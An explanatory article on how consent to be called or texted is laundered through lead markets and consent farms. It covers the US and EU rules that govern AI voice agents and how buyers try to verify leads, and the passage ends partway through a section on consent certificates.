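# Consent as a control on AI agents that contact people: how it is laundered and what makes it hold

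## What is consent to be contacted, and when does an AI agent need it?

Consent to be contacted is a person's permission for someone else to call, text or email them. In the United States, the European Union and many other places, companies generally need this permission before using machines to call or write to people for marketing. This requirement now applies to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent might phone a list of car owners, talk with whoever answers and book a visit for anyone who agrees. AI outreach is contact that an AI agent starts, whether by call, text, email or other message.

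Companies also buy and sell consent as part of a lead, which is a person's contact details with a claim that the person agreed to be contacted. The buyer often has little more than the vendor's word that the person agreed to anything. Consent laundering means turning narrow, weak or missing consent into consent that a caller can show.

### Two lawsuits from 2026

In July 2026 a plaintiff sued a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates in a Texas federal court over calls meant to find them clients. The firm works on mass torts, cases in which many people claim harm from the same product or event, so it needs large numbers of claimants. According to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*, the plaintiff alleges that the firms broke federal and Texas law by running a telemarketing campaign of AI-generated calls. The plaintiff wants to bring a class action on behalf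 of everyone in the same position.

*Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reported in November that a Massachusetts man was suing the dealership Cambridge Honda over repeated calls. He says the calls asked whether he would sell the dealership his car. He seeks class-action status.

These are allegations, and neither report establishes how the defendants got the phone numbers or whether they have a record of consent they could produce in court.

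Kalmowitz's headline refers to "AI robocalls", but the calls in the article are prerecorded. Such imprecision is hard to avoid because the person who answers can seldom tell what kind of machine is talking. They may not know which company is calling either. In February 2026, a prospective borrower sued the Michigan lender Mortgage One Funding, alleging that an artificial voice designed to pass for a real person pitched refinancing to people who had never agreed to a call (Mortgage Professional America, *Artificial voice cold calls spark class action against mortgage lender*, 2026). The complaint left open whether the lender placed the calls itself or paid others to place them.

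Money explains why these trades call so much. *Law firm claims it paid millions for lousy personal-injury leads* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a New York personal-injury firm claims it spent $300,000 a month on finding clients and got four settlements out of it. Car dealers need used cars to resell, and *What Dealerships Need to Know About Texting, Lead Generation, AI Outreach*, guidance on consent from the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists "we want to buy your car" campaigns among dealers' marketing. Consumer Reports found that dealers' AI voice agents remove the limits on how many pitches one employee can make in a day, for how many hours, and how persistently. Wages used to limit the number of sales calls, and once they no longer do, the need for permission has to limit calls more.

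### Why US law makes consent the condition

The main US law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). Congress passed it when an automated call meant a machine that played a tape. It found that people consider such calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever the message and whoever sends it. It concluded that the only effective protection was to ban the calls, except in emergencies or when the person called had consented. The ban therefore applies to any company that cannot show consent or another exemption.

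The Act has two main parts, which people often confuse. One part regulates the technology used to make a call. It prohibits calls to cellphones and home lines in an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's prior express consent, and it restricts certain automatic dialing equipment. A single call is enough to violate it. A recipient can sue over calls made in the past four years for $500 each, or up to $1,500 each if the caller broke the law knowingly.

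The other part covers people who have asked not to receive sales calls, through the national do-not-call list or by telling the company, and it applies even when a human is on the line. Under this part, they can sue only after receiving more than one call within twelve months. This part may not cover texts, because a federal appeals court held in July 2026 that a text is not a "telephone call" for this purpose, as Orrick's *Seventh Circuit holds texts are not 'telephone calls'* (2026) reported.

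For an AI agent that speaks, the first part matters most, because the artificial voice triggers the ban no matter how the agent chose or dialed the number. An agent that places a single call to one promising customer needs consent just as a machine calling a million numbers does.

Congress left "prior express consent" undefined. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes rules under the Act, took the view in 1992 that someone who knowingly gives out a phone number has in effect invited calls to it, unless they say otherwise. For example, a patient who leaves a number with a clinic can expect a recorded appointment reminder. No form or signature is necessary, but consent must come before the call, so an AI agent can't obtain it by opening the call with "Is it all right if I talk to you?"

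In 2012 the FCC adopted a stricter consent rule for marketing calls. Since October 2013, a marketing call in an artificial or prerecorded voice has required prior express *written* consent, which is an agreement signed on paper or electronically. The agreement must identify the phone number and authorize the seller (the company whose goods or services the call promotes) to deliver marketing by automatic dialing or by artificial or prerecorded voice. The person must also see a clear disclosure that signing authorizes such marketing and isn't required to buy anything.

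Plaintiffs plead both standards in the same suit. In one that RISMedia covered, a man named Torres alleged that he received prerecorded calls on May 22, 2025, on behalf of a company called Liberty Financial. He claims that the calls reached a cellphone without prior express consent, and also that they were telemarketing without prior express written consent. A company in that position might defeat the first claim by showing that he had once given it his number, and still lose on the second.

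If anyone disputes the consent, the company has to prove it. Fisher Phillips therefore tells dealers to keep the consent forms, to separate the disclosure from the general terms and conditions, and not to tick the box in advance. Because of this burden, callers need a consent record, which is the stored evidence of who agreed to what, when and how. A written record is much better evidence than somebody's memory of a conversation, but one company can also sell it to another.

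### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

Until a political stunt sped up an answer, it was unclear whether the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covered voices synthesized by software. The fullest account is in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

On January 19, 2024, political consultant Steve Kramer gave an associate a script, and the associate used AI to record it in President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged Democrats to skip New Hampshire's presidential primary and "save" their vote for November. Kramer ordered calls to about 25,000 numbers for the evening of January 21, two days before the vote. Without her permission, he had the caller ID show the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. By 7:12 p.m., some 9,581 calls had gone out. At $500 per call, damages would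 come to about $4.8 million if no exemption applied.

The message had an opt-out, a closing sentence on how to avoid future calls that the calling company, Voice Broadcasting, had suggested. It directed annoyed voters to call Sullivan's telephone. When voters and the League of Women Voters sued, Voice Broadcasting and its affiliate Life Corporation argued that they had not "initiated" the calls and that political calls to landlines need no consent. They did not argue under the TCPA that anyone had consented. The judge refused to dismiss the case.

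The FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to a company that had originated the calls, and its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced a proposal on AI voices about a week before the ruling came out, according to Cooley's *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024). The commissioners unanimously adopted the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) on February 2 and released it on February 8. It took effect at once because it is a declaratory ruling, which states what existing law already means.

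The FCC decided that the Act's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers current AI technologies that generate human voices. A caller who uses one needs the recipient's prior express consent unless there is an emergency or another exemption applies. Part of the FCC's reasoning, quoted in Steptoe's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI Generated Voices*, was that a cloned voice can persuade someone that a relative or another trusted person wants something from them.

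Kramer's message in the New Hampshire calls was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" covered it regardless of how the voice was made. The ruling matters much more for an agent that composes each sentence during the call. Nothing in such a call is recorded beforehand, and a company could have argued that the agent was more like a live employee than a tape. The FCC ruled out that argument by refusing any exemption for technology that purports to provide the equivalent of a live agent.

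Under the FCC's ruling, a call in an AI voice is lawful with the right consent, which for marketing must be written. Squire Patton Boggs' law firm memo *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) correctly explains that the ruling does not prohibit AI and requires no consent for using AI to write text. Many people mistook the ruling for a ban, encouraged by the headline of the FCC's (2024) news release, which claimed that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

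For an AI agent, the US federal position on consent comes out roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Phones someone in an AI voice to sell something | Prior express written consent |
| Phones a cellphone in an AI voice for another purpose, such as a reminder | Prior express consent |
| Phones a home landline in an AI voice for a noncommercial purpose | Often none, under FCC exemptions |
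| Phones about an emergency | None |
| Answers a call that the person placed | None |
| Sends a text that it wrote | Depends on the equipment that sends it; the 2024 ruling added nothing |

The fifth row follows from the verbs in the Act, which covers calls that someone "makes" or "initiates". The FCC stated this explicitly later in 2024, in a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that would also have required callers to disclose their use of AI when obtaining consent. That proposal points to a question the February ruling left open, whether a person who once agreed to recorded calls has also agreed to a conversation with an AI.

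The exemptions could also change. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

The ruling also carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. Judges may now decide what "artificial" means and whether "prior express consent" ever required a signature. The FCC's reading of "artificial" looks fairly safe, since it is hard to find an ordinary sense of the word that excludes a synthetic voice. The written standard is more open to challenge, because the word "written" appears nowhere in the part of the Act that it interprets.

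### The European rule

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires companies to get prior consent before using automated calling and communication systems that work without human intervention for direct marketing, whatever the voice sounds like. This covers an AI agent that dials and converses by itself, without any special ruling. It is less clear whether the rule covers a hybrid, such as a call that an employee starts with a click and the AI then conducts. Marketing email also requires prior consent, with an exception for a company's existing customers. The directive's consent rule is broader than the TCPA's because it covers email, but narrower because it applies only to marketing.

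The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 also gives Europe a general definition of consent, which the US rules lack. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative act, which rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. "Freely given" means that they could refuse without negative consequences. "Specific" means that the consent is for a particular purpose, so agreeing to receive a quote is not agreeing to anything else. "Informed" means that they know at least who is asking and why. The FCC's written standard has some of these elements, since it requires disclosures and bars making consent a condition of purchase, but American courts have no equivalent four-part test to apply to web forms.

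### Who stands between the person and the call

Real calls seldom fit the legal model in these systems, where one party asks and another agrees. The New Hampshire message involved five parties. Kramer commissioned it, and his associate made the audio. Voice Broadcasting ran the calling platform using the services and equipment of Life Corporation, which sent calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo vouched for the caller ID at the highest level, though it had not verified any link between the caller and the number, and later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. None of the five needed to have met any voters. Voice Broadcasting advertised that it would give clients a free phone list from a "database with hundreds of millions of records".

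A commercial call tends to involve more parties before it is placed. Suppose a *person* looking for a cheaper mortgage types a phone number into a *website*, often a comparison site that offers quotes from several companies in return for the visitor's details. A *lead generator*, which may own the website or merely pay for its traffic, collects those details and sells them. A *broker* may buy the lead and resell it. The *seller*, in this case the lender, wants the customer. The *caller*, which may be the seller or a contractor, places the call. An *AI vendor* supplies the agent that speaks, and a *phone carrier* puts the call on the network. The person dealt with the first of these companies but hears from the last few, so the terms of their consent have to be passed along intact.

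Whoever "initiates" a call must have consent for it. As the New Hampshire court explained, the FCC interprets the initiator as the party that took the steps necessary to physically place the call, or one so deeply involved in placing it that the law should treat it as the initiator. A seller that takes no part in the dialing can still be liable for a telemarketer acting on its behalf.

The AI vendor's position is less clear. A vendor whose software selects the number, dials it and holds the conversation looks much closer to the call than one that only supplies a language model. Plaintiffs' lawyers have a reason to press the point. A commentator in the National Law Review supposed that callers use OpenAI's models for hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day, that one in a hundred is illegal, and that each illegal one carries a $500 statutory penalty, which comes to around $1 billion of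 theoretical exposure daily. The commentator admits to having no statistics, so the volume and the illegal share are guesses, but the estimate does indicate where lawsuits may go.

### Four ways to launder a consent

By the time a lead reaches the caller, the record of consent is usually a line in a file with a name, a number, a date and perhaps a web address. The line can look the same whether or not the person agreed to be contacted, so software that checks only whether it exists will accept it either way. Consent can become invalid in four main ways as a lead is passed along, and more than one can affect the same lead.

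- Resale: companies pass a consent along for money until it reaches callers the person never had in mind.
- Bundling: a form folds agreement to calls from many companies, or on many subjects, into one click that the person makes for some other reason.
- Stretching: a caller treats a real consent as covering a subject, a channel or a technology that the person did not agree to, such as an AI voice.
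- Forgery: someone makes up the consent, for instance by having a bot fill in the form with a stranger's details.

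## How does one tick in a box become calls from many companies?

Bundling and resale usually affect the same lead, one after the other. The best evidence comes from the US market for health-insurance leads, where researchers and the government have both traced the process.

In *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) filled in forms on 105 websites that offer health-insurance quotes. They invented a different person for each site, with a new phone number and email address, and logged every call, text and email for 60 days. They also signed up as buyers and bought leads.

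Most of the government's evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which sued the lead marketplace MediaAlpha in August 2025. MediaAlpha settled at once, so no court has tested the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), though many of them rest on the company's internal messages.

### From the web page to the phone

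A person looking for health insurance usually starts with a search engine. In one search for "aca insurance" that the FTC reproduced, an ad for a MediaAlpha site appeared four places above HealthCare.gov, the official federal marketplace. MediaAlpha's sites had names like ObamacarePlans.com. A visitor there saw a promise of rates as low as $1 a day, a box for a ZIP code and a button to see plans and prices. Later pages asked for the visitor's date of birth and about pregnancy, tobacco and a list of serious illnesses. The last page asked for a name, address, phone number, email and household income.

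The form had a block of pale small print next to its final button. In a version from January 2023, submitting the form authorized MediaAlpha's subsidiary QuoteLab, "one or more of" Kaiser Permanente, and a linked group of marketing partners to contact the person for telemarketing. The authorization covered automated dialing, prerecorded messages, artificial voices, texts and emails, even for numbers on a do-not-call list. The text also stated that consent was not required to buy anything. Pressing the button counted as agreement, so there was no box to tick.

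This consent has most of what the FCC's written standard requires, including the phone number and the mention of artificial voices that an AI caller would need. But it doesn't make clear who will call.

According to the FTC, visitors who pressed the button got ads from other companies instead of the plans and prices. Clicking on those ads often led to another form with more questions, so one person could give several consents in an evening of shopping.

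The next step is the sale, which often takes the form of a "ping-post" auction:

1. The seller's software sends possible buyers a "ping", which describes the lead without identifying the person. It might contain a location and a health condition.
2. Buyers who want the lead send back bids.
3. The winner receives the "post", which is the full record with the name and phone number.

NextGen Leads, a marketplace that Vekaria and colleagues used, runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. QuoteWizard, owned by the comparison site LendingTree, lets buyers pick ZIP codes and set a daily limit.

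An *exclusive* lead goes to one buyer, while a *shared* lead goes to several. Exclusivity and freshness account for much of the price:

| What the buyer gets | Price per lead |
|---|---|
| Fresh lead from QuoteWizard, from the cheapest shared type to the dearest exclusive one | $4 to $55 |
| Fresh lead from NextGen Leads | $4 to $30 |
| Shared lead 3 to 30 days old, from the broker Aged Lead Store | up to $2 |
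| Shared lead 31 to 85 days old, from the same broker | up to $1 |
| Shared lead 86 to 365 days old, from the same broker | up to $0.40 |

MediaAlpha also sold live calls, in which it phoned the person and transferred whoever answered to a telemarketer. Some of these calls sold for over $100.

Buying a lead is quick and easy. While filling in QuoteWizard's form as an invented person, the researchers bought that person's lead through the buyers' portal for $4. None of the three platforms asked them to show that they ran a legitimate business. The records were also inaccurate. About 80% of the QuoteWizard leads had the same height and weight, which its form never asks for.

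Several companies now have the same phone number, and each has an incentive to call it first. Half of the first calls in the study came within two minutes of the form being submitted, and four fifths came within 24 minutes. The FTC found an internal MediaAlpha note that described consumers "feeling bombarded" as every buyer called at once.

Brokers then buy up the old leads in bulk and resell them for months at falling prices, as the table shows. In a second round of forms, Vekaria and colleagues saw calls pick up again after about 30 days, which they attributed to intermediaries passing leads on to new buyers. That's plausible but not certain, because they never answered the phone and so couldn't tell who was calling or where the caller had got the number.

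### The list behind the link

The marketing-partner list connects all these callers to the person's one click. In December 2022 the FCC's Enforcement Bureau had to decide whether such a list could establish consent to calls about student loans.

Urth Access, a small phone company that carried student-loan robocalls, appeared with its associates to be responsible for about 40% of all such calls in October 2022, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Urth Access, LLC* (2022). The recorded message told people to press 5 to have their loans dismissed. When the industry group that traces illegal calls asked for proof of consent, Urth Access produced logs listing the websites where people had supposedly agreed. None of the sites seemed to have anything to do with student loans, and at best they had collected consent to calls about health insurance. But they mentioned "marketing partners" and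 linked to another website that listed 5,329 of them.

The Bureau concluded that this did not show consent to calls from any of the 5,329 companies on the list, and told US phone companies to investigate the traffic and stop it. Reading the list at five seconds a name would take more than seven hours, and the reader would learn only the companies' names.

Fluent, a New York company that collects leads by offering gift cards and jobs, had a shorter list that was no more informative. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023) describes an alphabetical list that could have hundreds of entries, with a note at the top that a "select group" of them might call. Some of the entries were "CAC", "RMC" and "SaveToday". One Fluent client used the name "Support First" to sell cruises, home warranties and hearing aids, and "Career Advisor"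 to sell walk-in tubs and prescription delivery. Clients could also transfer a call to another seller that wasn't on the list.

MediaAlpha's lists often ended with links to further lists, so the number of companies could reach the thousands, too many for anyone to read. The lists may still leave out the company that calls. Vekaria and colleagues noticed that when a new buyer signs up with a lead platform, the platform doesn't add that buyer to the list that consumers see. The researchers had signed up as buyers themselves, and no visitor could have found them on a list.

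When an AI agent checks consent before it calls, finding its company's name on a partner list would establish very little, since the Urth Access list had 5,329 names and the FCC rejected it for all of them. If the name weren't on the list, the agent would have a good reason not to call.

### Consent farms and their penalties

The FTC calls businesses like Fluent "consent farms" because their websites exist to collect people's consent to be called. Fluent claimed to get over 900,000 registrations a day. From January 2018 to December 2019, it sold more than 620 million leads for $93.4 million, or about 15 cents each.

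A visitor to one of its reward sites typically went through these steps, according to the FTC:

- An ad promised something like a $750 payment, and the first page showed a picture of a gift card and an easy question about online shopping.
- The next screens asked the visitor to confirm an email address and then to fill in "the basics", meaning name, address, date of birth, gender and mobile number.
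- A survey of up to dozens of questions followed. In one example, answering a question about cancer in the family also counted as agreeing to calls from a law firm and unnamed third parties about the drug Zantac.
- A final screen, which again showed the gift card, had the visitor tick "I CONFIRM" to finish registering. In small gray text, the same tick agreed to recorded sales calls from Fluent's marketing partners.

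To get the gift card, the visitor then had to take up a series of paid offers, as many as 25 for a $1,000 reward. Between February 2017 and March 2020, 187 million people registered and 7,527 received a reward.

The cancer question is one way a law firm can get a "consent" from a possible client, though nothing connects Fluent to the mass-tort firms sued in Texas in July 2026.

The FTC also argued that lead generators can't get consent to prerecorded sales calls on a seller's behalf, a position that would end much of this trade. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule, which is separate from the TCPA, requires a written agreement with a specific seller before such a call, and the FTC holds that the seller or its telemarketer must get that agreement directly from the person. The law firm Venable's *FTC Settlements with Lead Generators Offer Roadmap for Consumer Consent* (2023) repeated the point for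 marketers. If the FTC is right, Fluent's consents were useless for prerecorded sales calls no matter how clearly it worded the page. But Fluent settled and accepted a civil penalty in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023), so the case never tested the argument.

Response Tree, in California, ran more than 50 such websites. One of them, PatriotRefi.com, offered quotes for refinancing a home. The FTC alleged that many or all of the people who filled in its form never got a quote. At its peak, the company had an average of 10,000 "real-time" leads for sale each day. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Settles Suit Against Lead Generator* that Response Tree and its president had agreed to a court order over claims that they assisted illegal telemarketing. The Record reported that the order included a $7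 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company said it couldn't pay.

In August 2025, MediaAlpha agreed to pay $45 million, which the FTC said would go to refunds. The company's 2024 revenue was about $865 million, so the judgment equaled about 19 days of revenue. MediaAlpha sold about 119 million leads in 2024, but that figure includes clicks on ads and live calls, so fewer people than that must have filled in forms. The order also requires MediaAlpha to get express informed consent before it collects, sells or discloses anyone's personal information.

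The FTC announced a second settlement that day, for $100 million, with the insurance seller Assurance IQ. That case was mostly about what the company's telemarketers told customers about the cost and coverage of health plans, so it is little help in understanding how the company got permission to call, although people often mention the two settlements together.

MediaAlpha's staff seem to have known what its forms led to. In 2023 a manager testing the mobile site entered her real phone number by mistake and told her colleagues that "the unthinkable happened". A senior director working on compliance joked that she should get a new number.

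### Counting the calls

One person complained to MediaAlpha of 47 calls in a day, and another of nearly 80 after using a site that had looked official. People who complain have probably had worse experiences than most, so the 105 test numbers are a better guide to the usual volume.

In the 30 days before Vekaria and colleagues submitted the forms, the 105 numbers got fewer than 15 calls in total. Afterwards, 78% of them got at least one. The paper gives the total as 6,819 calls in one place and 8,214 in another, or between 83 and 100 for each number that got any. Its stated average of 281 per profile fits neither total. The calls were very unevenly spread. The number used on moneygeek.com got 660, while the median phone rang for a total of 19 minutes over the 60 days, which means at least 19 calls because no call could ring for longer than a minute.

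The 105 profiles also received 674 texts and 166 emails. The texts reached 38% of the profiles, and the emails reached 21%. One profile got 209 texts from 59 senders.

Nobody answered the test phones. Shoppers who do answer might get fewer calls, because they buy something or ask the callers to stop, or more calls, because answering shows that the number works.

Suppose that a form links to a list of 1,000 marketing partners (all figures in this example are illustrative). Five of them buy the lead on the first day. A broker offers it to ten other companies after 30 days, and to ten more after 90.

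Each sale earns the buyer $500. The first call to a fresh lead has a 2% chance of making a sale, which drops to 0.5% for a lead that is 30 days old and 0.15% at 90 days. Every further call by the same company has half the chance of the one before. A call is worth placing if

chance of a sale × $500 > cost of the call.

If a call by a human salesperson costs $1 on average, including unanswered calls, and a sale is worth $500, the company keeps calling as long as the chance of a sale is above 0.2%. For a fresh lead whose chances on successive calls are 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%, it stops after the fourth call. With an AI agent that sells equally well at 10 cents a call, it keeps calling until the chance falls to 0.02%.

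| Age of the lead | Companies | Calls each, human | Calls each, AI | All calls, human | All calls, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 5 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 35 |
| 30 days | 10 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 90 days | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 40 | 115 |

With AI callers, the person who filled in the form gets nearly three times as many calls, and the companies spend $11.50 on them instead of $40. Most of the extra calls come from old leads. A 90-day-old lead wasn't worth calling for a company with human callers, even if the lead was free, but with AI it is worth three calls from each of ten companies. If the AI were only half as good at selling, the person would still get 90 calls.

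The example simplifies the real costs. Many lead buyers already use automatic dialers that connect a salesperson only when someone picks up, so unanswered calls are already cheap and an AI agent saves only the cost of the conversation. The example also ignores the price of the lead. On the other hand, it keeps the number of buyers fixed, when cheaper calls would probably attract more.

The example also leaves out the law. Under the TCPA, a call without consent can cost $500, so if one call in a thousand led to a successful claim, it would add an average of 50 cents to every call. That is five times what an AI call costs in the example, and adding it cuts the AI total from 115 calls to 65. Human callers would also cut back, but 50 cents is only half of what their calls already cost. So a company with AI callers has more reason than one with human callers to care whether a consent is good,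 if people sue over calls they didn't consent to.

### Does the tick mean anything?

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two of Fluent's pages in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). Stephanie Hernandez had visited a site offering free samples, and Erica Russell had visited one offering a gift card. Both then received calls or texts selling debt relief for Freedom, and they sued under the TCPA. Fluent and Freedom argued that the women had agreed to take any dispute to private arbitration when they pressed a large green "continue" button. Two lines of tiny gray text near the button mentioned the terms and conditions.

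The court held that unless a company can show that a visitor actually knew of its website's terms, those terms bind the visitor only if the page gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the visitor does something that unambiguously shows agreement. Fluent's pages met neither condition. The judges found the text barely legible and the links hard to recognize as links. They also didn't accept that pressing "continue" meant agreeing to anything in the gray text; Hernandez's button, for example, asked her to confirm her ZIP code.

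The ruling is about arbitration and doesn't decide whether the women had consented to calls. But it weakens claims of consent from pages like these, because the FCC's standard also requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure. A court that finds the arbitration clause too inconspicuous will struggle to accept a telemarketing clause in the same gray print.

But lead generators can easily get around the ruling. The court noted that judges routinely enforce agreements when a site displays the terms and makes people tick a box marked "I agree". A lead generator could put its consent wording in large black type beside such a box and still link to the same 5,329 companies. Visitors would certainly notice the request but still have no idea who was going to call.

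In a private lawsuit, Fluent's general counsel was asked whether the company had tested if people knew what they were agreeing to. He answered by asking which part of the TCPA requires them to be aware of it. That is hard to defend as a reading of the word "consent," but it accurately describes the lead market, where buyers pay for a record that someone clicked, whether or not the person understood.

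The legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued that this is a general problem with consent in privacy law, and that better forms won't solve it. In law, consent can make an otherwise wrongful act legitimate. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, calls this "moral magic", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Heidi Hurd. In the usual American approach, a company posts a notice and the law treats people as consenting if they carry on or fail to opt out. Solove regards this consent as largely a fiction.

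To decide sensibly whether to tick the box on one quote form, a visitor would have to find out who the partners are, what they sell, whom they might resell the visitor's details to and how often each one calls. The visitor would have to do the same for the next form. Hardly anyone does this, and it would be foolish to try just to get a price.

Solove proposes that such "murky" consent should still give a company a license, but a weak and restricted one that regulators can invalidate. The license should come with four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risk. For a health-insurance form, the duty about expectations would probably allow a few calls about health insurance in the days after the request. It would rule out the identity-theft and debt-relief packages that, the FTC says, some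 of MediaAlpha's partners pitched to these same people. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024), an invited response to Solove, also discusses how to make consent itself more meaningful.

For telephone calls, Solove's proposal has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what the visitor was thinking, which no caller can check. But "reasonable expectations" is vague, and a company deciding whether its AI agent may dial a number would prefer a rule it can test.

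Companies that buy shared leads have two fair replies. People use comparison sites to get offers from several companies, so a form that led to only one call would defeat its purpose. Small sellers also need shared leads. An independent insurance agent who can afford $4 for a shared lead may not be able to afford $55 for an exclusive one, and can't outbid a national insurer for search ads. The study gives this some support, since it found that the platforms sell to thousands of small independent buyers. In *Petition IMC v. FCC* (2024), the Insurance Marketing Coalition, a trade group, challenged an FCC rule meant to end shared leads, and a court later struck the rule down.

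The first point can justify five companies, or perhaps ten, but not 5,329. People who want several quotes also don't necessarily want several phone calls. Many who wrote to MediaAlpha had expected to see the prices on the screen, as the site had promised. One asked whether anyone would want to talk to 50 insurance salespeople. Only about 171,000 people asked MediaAlpha to stop the contact in 2023, which is few for a company that sold 119 million leads the next year. But someone who has just had calls from a dozen strangers may well not know that MediaAlpha exists.

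Small sellers' limited budgets are a reason to keep shared leads cheap, but they don't broaden what the person agreed to. A site could keep leads cheap by sharing each one with a handful of agents named on the form, though it would lose the income from later resales. In defending its rule, the FCC pointed out that a shopper's single click could "consent" to robocalls from hundreds or thousands of partners across unrelated businesses, and an independent insurance agent doesn't need consent that covers all those companies.

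## Can a company tell whether the consent it bought is real, and who pays if it is not?

A company that buys leads can catch many fake consents with cheap checks, but the record of a web form can't show who filled it in. If a consent turns out to be fake, US courts generally make the company that placed the call pay, even if it honestly believed its supplier. A seller that hired someone else to place the call sometimes avoids liability.

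### A lead that passed through four companies

On August 9, 2019, Joseph Mantha received a text that began "I'm Amanda with QuoteWizard messaging you about your car insurance coverage." QuoteWizard, the lead platform, sent him seven texts in five days and an eighth the following week. His number was on the national do-not-call list, and he sued. QuoteWizard argued that he had used a website called Snappy Auto to agree to be contacted.

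In *Mantha v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC* (2022), the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts traced that consent to its source. Fenix Media, a Bosnian company that said it ran the website, sold the lead to Plural, which sold it to RevPoint, which sold it to QuoteWizard. Each company guaranteed by contract that the lead complied with the TCPA, although RevPoint had no independent way to verify that.

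The evidence of consent fell apart during the lawsuit:

- The record gave two IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) for Mantha's supposed visit. One belonged to a customer in New Jersey and the other to a customer in Massachusetts. These customers, or relatives who used the connections, denied under oath that they had any link to Mantha or had ever visited the site.
- The lead had an ID number from Jornaya, a company that verifies leads. A Jornaya representative testified that the number had no connection to Mantha or to Snappy Auto. QuoteWizard blamed Plural for attaching the wrong number by accident.
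- Mantha swore that he had never visited the site.

QuoteWizard could argue only that "someone, somewhere, entered Mantha's actual personal information" on the website. The judge answered that this wouldn't show Mantha himself had consented, and ruled for him on consent without a trial. Mantha had failed to keep his browser history, but the judge wrote that QuoteWizard would lose even if the court assumed he had visited the site.

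The court didn't need to find out who had made the record. A bot could have submitted the form, a stranger could have typed in Mantha's details, or someone in the chain could have assembled the record later. The judge also left open whether QuoteWizard received the Jornaya number with the lead or later. The timing matters to a buyer because anyone who supplies a record after a complaint already knows what it needs to show. Urth Access, for instance, produced its student-loan consent logs only when investigators asked for them.

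### Warning signs at Royal Seas Cruises

Forged leads are hard to spot one at a time, but thousands of them can leave a pattern. Royal Seas Cruises hired a company called Prospects DM to find customers for its cruise packages. Prospects called people using prerecorded voices, asked them questions and transferred the promising ones to Royal Seas. Between January 2017 and June 2018, it transferred 2.1 million calls.

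The consents supposedly came from websites such as diabeteshealth.info, where visitors entered their details and clicked "next" after seeing a consent box. Prospects attributed 80,081 of its 2017 transfers to that site, or about 220 a day, and only some of its calls led to transfers. The plaintiffs' expert testified that this was implausible at best, and that several other sites had very little traffic.

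The customer records were another warning. Of the 560 people who made purchases after Prospects transferred their calls, 13% had a phone number that didn't match the consent data Prospects had given Royal Seas. For 31%, the number, the last name or both didn't match. John McCurley, one of the people who sued, had a phone number that Prospects listed under "Jose Fernandez". Royal Seas' staff greeted transferred callers by the first names Prospects supplied, so they had many chances to notice when a name was wrong.

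*20MM Marketing Calls to Sell 560 Cruise Tickets* (2022), on the lawyers' blog TCPAWorld, put the total at 20 million calls, or about one sale for every 36,000 calls. Most people who had really asked about cruises would have been more likely to buy.

A lead buyer could check its leads in an afternoon with a spreadsheet by comparing the number from each website with the site's traffic, and the name on each lead with the name the person gives on the phone. An AI agent could compare the names on every call and stop buying from a supplier with many mismatches. But it would discover a mismatch only after making the unlawful call.

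### What a certificate can prove

To check a consent before calling, many companies rely on third-party certificates, of which TrustedForm and Jornaya's are the best known. They work roughly like this:

1. The lead generator adds the certificate company's code to its web form.
2. When a visitor opens the form, the code creates an ID and starts recording. It can capture the wording on the page, the time, the IP address and the visitor's clicks.
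3. The lead generator sells the ID along with the lead.
4. The buyer looks up the ID and compares the recording with the lead.

Jornaya's product TCPA Guardian is supposed to confirm whether a consumer gave consent that satisfies the TCPA, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). A website visitor, Loretta Williams, sued Jornaya, claiming that TCPA Guardian had wiretapped her in violation of California privacy law. A federal court in California ruled for Jornaya in November 2024. Still, the product has a privacy drawback, because its code has to watch what visitors do on the page to prove that some of them consented.

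| What the buyer wants to know | Can a certificate settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did a page with this wording load at this time? | Yes |
| Did someone submit the form? | Yes |
| Does the certificate belong to this lead? | Yes, if the buyer looks it up |
| Does the wording cover this caller and an AI voice? | Only if the buyer reads it |
| Who was typing? | No |
| Does the phone number belong to that person? | No |

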